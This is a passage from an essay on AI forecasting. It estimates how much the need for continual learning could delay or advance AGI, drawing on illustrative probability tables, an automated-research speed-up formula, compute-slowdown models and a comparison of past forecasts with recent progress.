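However, the learning condition is almost the reverse of continual learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worry that people acquire many skills over years, from feedback that comes one step at a time. They would solve this with better simulation or parallel practice, so that an AI wouldn't have to learn on the job. They point out that AlphaZero mastered chess by playing 44 million games in nine hours, while Waymo had spent 14 years on driverless cars, partly because it had to collect experience on real roads. Their model covers a single deadline, so it doesn't show by how many years the condition delays the forecast date. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer.

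### If AGI has to wait for continual learning

A simpler way to estimate the delay is to forecast continual learning and everything else AGI needs separately, then combine the two forecasts. The table does this with invented probabilities. Each figure is the percentage chance that something has arrived by the start of the given year.

| Start of | Everything else | Continual learning | AGI needs both, independent | AGI needs both, fully correlated | Even chance that AGI doesn't need continual learning |
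|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 18 |
| 2030 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| 2032 | 65 | 50 | 32.5 | 50 | 49 |
| 2035 | 80 | 70 | 56 | 70 | 68 |
| Median | 2030 | 2032 | About 2034 | 2032 | About 2032 |

A forecast that leaves out continual learning has a median of 2030, so it gives a 50% chance of meeting AGI's other requirements by then. Suppose AGI also needs continual learning, which has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030. If the two are independent, the chance of having both by then is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The median moves to early 2034, later than the median for either one alone.

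A requirement can therefore delay AGI even if the forecaster expects it to be met first. Suppose the chances for continual learning were 40, 60, 75 and 90%. The median date for continual learning would be the start of 2029, a year before the median for everything else, but the median for having both would still be early 2032.

The delay is smaller if the two are correlated. In the extreme case, anything that delays one delays the other equally, and AGI arrives with the slower of them, in 2032. The correlation is probably only partial. The same companies, researchers and chips drive both kinds of progress, so a funding crisis or an acceleration in research would affect both. But a new learning method could also depend on when somebody happens to have the right idea, which could be 2027 or 2037.

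The last column is for someone who is undecided about whether AGI needs continual learning. It averages the "everything else" and independent columns, and its median is early 2032. With these numbers, each additional 25 percentage points of belief that AGI needs continual learning moves the median about a year later, so 25% gives 2031 and 75% gives 2033.

The ends of the forecast change more than the median. When AGI needs both and they are independent, the chance of AGI by 2028 falls from 30% to 6%, and the chance of still not having it in 2035 rises from 20% to 44%. The assumption therefore matters much more to a government preparing for AGI within two years than the four-year shift in the median suggests.

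All of this assumes that the 2030 forecast left out continual learning. A forecast that extends a trend sustained by earlier breakthroughs may already allow for another, such as continual learning.

### If automated research shortens the wait

Patel (2025) gave the lack of continual learning as his first reason for expecting a longer wait. Kokotajlo's answer was that automated research would shorten the wait, and this is also easy to put into numbers. Suppose that continual learning would arrive at date C if research kept its ordinary pace, and that AI makes research s times as fast from date A. Continual learning then arrives at

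A + (C − A) / s.

Let A be mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder in the spring of 2026, and let C be mid-2032, close to Patel's date for learning on the job. Four years of ordinary research remain at date A. If s is 2, that work takes two years and continual learning arrives in mid-2030. If s is 5, it takes less than ten months and continual learning arrives in early 2029. These values are again illustrative, since nobody has measured A, C or s.

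The speed-up also determines which of the other two numbers matters more. Suppose continual learning is much harder than Patel thought and would ordinarily take until mid-2042. Those ten extra years of research would delay it by only two years with a fivefold speed-up, but by five years with a twofold one. The larger the expected speed-up, the less the forecast depends on how hard continual learning is and the more it depends on when AI will automate coding.

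People disagree so much about s partly because the best available measurement covers a different quantity. METR's estimate of a 1.9-times speed-up at Anthropic is for progress on an index of easily checked tasks, with human researchers still in charge. In the formula, s is the average speed-up on one problem, getting AI to learn on the job, after AI has taken over the coding. It could be higher than 1.9 because the AIs would be better and would keep improving, or lower because learning on the job is unusually slow to test.

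Slow tests can have a large effect. Suppose that one of the four remaining years is spent waiting to see whether deployed AIs improve over several months, and that only the other three years can be sped up. A fivefold speed-up then leaves 1 + 3/5, or 1.6 years, so the overall speed-up is only 2.5 times and continual learning arrives in early 2030. Even infinitely fast coding and analysis wouldn't make the date earlier than mid-2029.

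The formula also works only if A comes before C. If AI has to learn from experience before it can automate research, continual learning still takes until 2032.

### How the published shifts compare

Most published estimates of how far a date moves are about computing power or the shape of a trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's time horizons if companies' computing power stopped growing so fast. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, A. Algorithms improve at the rate

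dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute that a company spends on experiments. β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much more experiments help. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower growth in computing power therefore hurts twice, by making training runs smaller than they would have been and by slowing the search for better algorithms. If a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

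Whitfill and colleagues checked this last condition on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope fitted both families fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the check decisive.

OpenAI's own projections show its spending growth slowing from about 2028. In a forecast based on those projections, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

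The model assumes that computing power, not the number of researchers, limits the search for algorithms, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed it up. This is equivalent to setting s to 1 in the formula for automated research.

The table compares this result with other published shifts and with the two illustrations.

| Change in assumption | Basis | Effect | Does it concern continual learning? |
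|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs continual learning, which is independent of other progress | Invented numbers | AGI about 4 years later | Yes |
| AGI needs continual learning, which is fully correlated with other progress | Invented numbers | AGI 2 years later | Yes |
| Even chance that AGI needs it | Invented numbers | AGI about 2 years later | Yes |
| Research is twice as fast from mid-2028 | Invented numbers | Continual learning 2 years earlier | Yes |
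| Research is five times as fast from mid-2028 | Invented numbers | Continual learning about 3 years earlier | Yes |
| Kokotajlo's view of automated research replaces Patel's | Their forecasts of June 2025 | Learning on the job about 4 years earlier | Yes, but this compares two people's judgements |
| Faster-than-human learning is certain | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Chance by 2043 rises from 0.4% to 1% | Partly |
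| Time horizons grow exponentially, with no built-in acceleration | Kokotajlo's settings in the AI Futures Model | Automated Coder 5 years later | Only indirectly |
| AI speeds up AI research | Davidson's update of Cotra's model, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* | AGI 10 years earlier | No |
| Newer data on computing power and algorithms | Sarma and colleagues | AGI around 2030 instead of 2040 | No |
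| Growth in computing power slows | Whitfill and colleagues | One-month horizon 4 years later at 50% reliability, 7 years at 80% | No |

The gap between Kokotajlo and Patel is the only published difference in years that directly concerns continual learning. Several of the other differences are at least as large. A forecaster who is unsure whether AGI needs continual learning may be even less sure how fast computing power will grow, and in these examples changing either assumption can move the date by four years.

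The shifts can't be added together, because they apply to different milestones and some of them overlap. For instance, Davidson's update of Cotra's model added AI's help with research, which overlaps with raising s. The shifts also come from models that have had little testing. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's.

### What happens if spending slows first?

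The first illustration assumes that the date for everything else stays fixed even if continual learning arrives late. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasts on LessWrong, gives a reason to think that a late arrival could cause a longer delay than this assumption implies.

Nesov expects the rapid growth in spending on training systems to end between 2027 and 2029 unless AGI arrives first, because companies can't keep raising enough money to sustain it. New models would reflect the slowdown about a year later. He describes continual learning as a separate research problem that could take an unknown number of years to solve. He says *AI 2027* assumes that both scaling and continual learning will succeed in 2027. If continual learning arrives after the period of rapid growth, other AI progress will also be slower by then.

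Suppose that AGI takes two more years of work at the current pace after continual learning arrives, and that the pace halves at the start of 2029. If continual learning arrives at the start of 2027, the work finishes just as the slowdown begins. If it arrives two years later, the same work takes four years and finishes at the start of 2033, which delays AGI by four years.

The delay added by the slowdown depends on how much work is left once continual learning arrives. If developers could do nearly all of that work in advance, the slowdown would make little difference. Similarly, in the compute-delay formula for biological anchors, the same shortfall takes longer to make up when effective compute grows more slowly.

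Nesov thinks that if every company is working on continual learning and it still hasn't appeared by 2028, it may well take several more years. In the first illustration, continual learning had a 20% chance of arriving by the start of 2028 and a median arrival date of 2032. If 2028 began without it, the median would move to mid-2033, even if the forecaster hadn't concluded that the problem was harder than it looked.

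Even if continual learning arrives early, it might not bring AGI forward by much. In a later discussion, Nesov argued that continual learning wouldn't by itself produce AGI between 2026 and 2028. Reinforcement learning can already make models superhuman at narrow skills, but developers have to set up the training for each skill. He thinks AGI needs a much more general version of this training, and that remembering a job isn't equivalent to it. He makes an exception for continual learning in which AIs automatically set up such training for themselves.

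He does think that continual learning could greatly increase the use of AI, and so secure the money for training systems of more than five gigawatts by 2028 to 2030. Timing therefore matters more, because only an early success could help pay for that growth. Another participant thought he was underrating continual learning, since an AI that kept learning should be able to complete much longer tasks.

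### The case for earlier dates

Continual learning could also arrive soon and bring AGI earlier than a forecast that ignored it would predict. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that current models already have two superhuman kinds of memory, the knowledge in their weights and the contents of their context window, and lack only a way to move information from one to the other. If one is fairly easy to build, models could quickly make much better use of the abilities they already have.

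The essay's evidence comes mainly from Google's Titans and HOPE designs. In one experiment, researchers taught models two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on ordinary in-context learning lost the first language when it was taught the second. A version with three sets of weights that changed at different speeds almost matched the result for learning one language alone.

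This is a much more direct test of retention than most benchmarks, but learning two languages falls far short of learning a job. The experiments with this type of memory used models of up to eight billion parameters. The essay also acknowledges that current models are affordable to run partly because they can serve many users at once, which would be harder if each user had a separate set of changing weights. It therefore considers the most likely first uses to be those where developers compute the updates offline and share them among many users.

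One reader thought data was the biggest bottleneck to continual learning. Models train on long documents such as books, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and doing better the next time. The reader thought Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning, but that nobody has trained it on data that would reveal this. Wealthy developers could probably afford to collect such data, so if the reader is right, continual learning could arrive without a new discovery.

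The essay doesn't give a date for AGI. The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell from about seven months to four or five after 2024, which many people credit to reinforcement learning, and the essay suggests that continual learning could cause another such jump, especially on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 could hold 200,000 tokens in its context, but METR allowed it eight million per task, so on the longest attempts it had to keep compressing its record of earlier work.

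If continual learning arrived today and shortened the doubling time in the same proportion, from four months to about 2.6, getting from a 16-hour horizon to a work-year would take 18 months instead of 28. That ten-month gain is modest compared with the delays in the other illustrations, but it could be much larger for jobs that depend on months of experience, which METR's horizons don't measure.

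In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander makes a different argument for not adding years to a forecast. He is responding to people who expect AGI to be far off because it needs a fundamentally new method, though he doesn't mention continual learning. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years has even odds of lasting another t. The last advance as important as the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, came nine years ago, so by this rule the next one should take about nine more. An advance as important as deep learning should take about 16.

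These estimates are medians, and the early end of the range is much closer. In the usual version of the rule, after a wait of t years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is x / (t + x). This gives a 25% chance within three years for the transformer and within a little over five for deep learning. Alexander concludes that even people who think AGI needs such an advance should take the late 2020s and early 2030s seriously. He regards the rule's estimates as an upper bound on the wait, because AI has far more researchers than before and AI will soon help them.

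His conclusion about the next few years seems right, but the same rule gives a median of about 2035 for an advance like the transformer. That is still a considerable delay for a forecast that would otherwise be 2030.

The rule's median also depends heavily on what counts as a comparable advance, which the rule itself doesn't determine. Khoja and Hiscott expect continual learning to need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, which appeared two years ago, and that comparison gives a median of 2028. But researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for more than 35 years without solving it, and applying the rule to the age of that problem gives a median in the 2060s.

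Alexander has two further reasons to expect little delay. The first is that a new method would not need years of scaling up. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build larger systems, but a method invented in 2030 could use computers already built by then. This is a good reply to Nesov, at least if the new method runs well on those computers. The slowdown in spending would then matter less, because most of the necessary growth would have happened before the discovery.

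The second is that new methods tend to take over when old ones stop benefiting from scale. Alexander expects AI companies to stay with language models as long as the models keep improving, and then to try the alternatives that researchers have already proposed. After a few months of confusion, progress would continue at the old rate from wherever it had stopped. So he thinks extending the current trend is the best forecast even if language models never become AGI.

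That argument partly fits continual learning, since companies could pick up existing proposals such as Titans and HOPE. But progress might not visibly stop without continual learning, because scores on self-contained tasks could keep rising. Companies would then have to notice the problem another way, perhaps from customers who stopped replacing staff with AI. Finding a suitable method could also take much longer than a few months, because the existing proposals might all fail at scale.

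### Have forecasts that left it out been too fast?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI had advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the most pessimistic. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If leaving out continual learning made forecasts too optimistic, AI should have fallen behind most of them.

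Todd doesn't sort the forecasts by how they treat continual learning, but his own, from March 2025, didn't include it among the drivers of progress. He argued that AI would keep improving through larger initial training, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use, and better agent software. He now says that most of the figures he gave then were either on track or too slow.

His later forecasts for specific tests were also too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. He expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to be three hours at the end of 2026, but AI reached that level in April.

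Forecasts for original mathematics were off by much more. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to confirm the result.

These results show that the lack of continual learning hasn't slowed progress on tasks like mathematics problems and programming contests enough for the forecasts to have overestimated it. They don't show that AI can do without continual learning in general, because a mathematics problem contains nearly everything a solver needs to know and a programming contest lasts only hours. Todd doesn't mention continual learning when explaining his own errors. He says he expected growth to fall partway back to the slower trend from before 2024 and underestimated how quickly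 a low score can rise once a model starts to improve.

Revenue is a better test, because customers pay for ordinary work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. This also counts against Nesov's timetable, since faster revenue growth could keep investment rising for longer. But some of the revenue comes from coding, where substitutes for continual learning work unusually well, so it is weaker evidence about other jobs.

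*AI 2027* is the natural comparison because it explicitly includes continual learning. Todd estimates that overall progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but revenue has grown faster. The scenario has the largest company making $38 billion a year in revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was making around $65 billion. Neither difference is much evidence about continual learning, because the scenario's daily weight updates don't begin until January 2027.

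AI hasn't had a large effect on employment or economic growth, the measures that depend most on learning on the job. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which he thinks was clearly correct, from the prediction that it would transform the world. He finds the lack of disruption more puzzling because AI has improved so rapidly.

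The lack of continual learning would help explain that puzzle, but so would slow adoption, legal restrictions and unreliability. The puzzle is also smaller than Hanania suggests, because Todd and most of the forecasters he scored didn't expect large effects on jobs or GDP by now. So the absence of those effects doesn't show that their forecasts were too fast.

The dates predicted for continual learning itself are only beginning to arrive. Sholto Douglas said in December 2025 that it would probably be solved satisfactorily during 2026. If his estimate of about a year slips as much as other company leaders' six-month predictions did, the solution would arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. That range includes Kokotajlo's original date and ends before Patel's.
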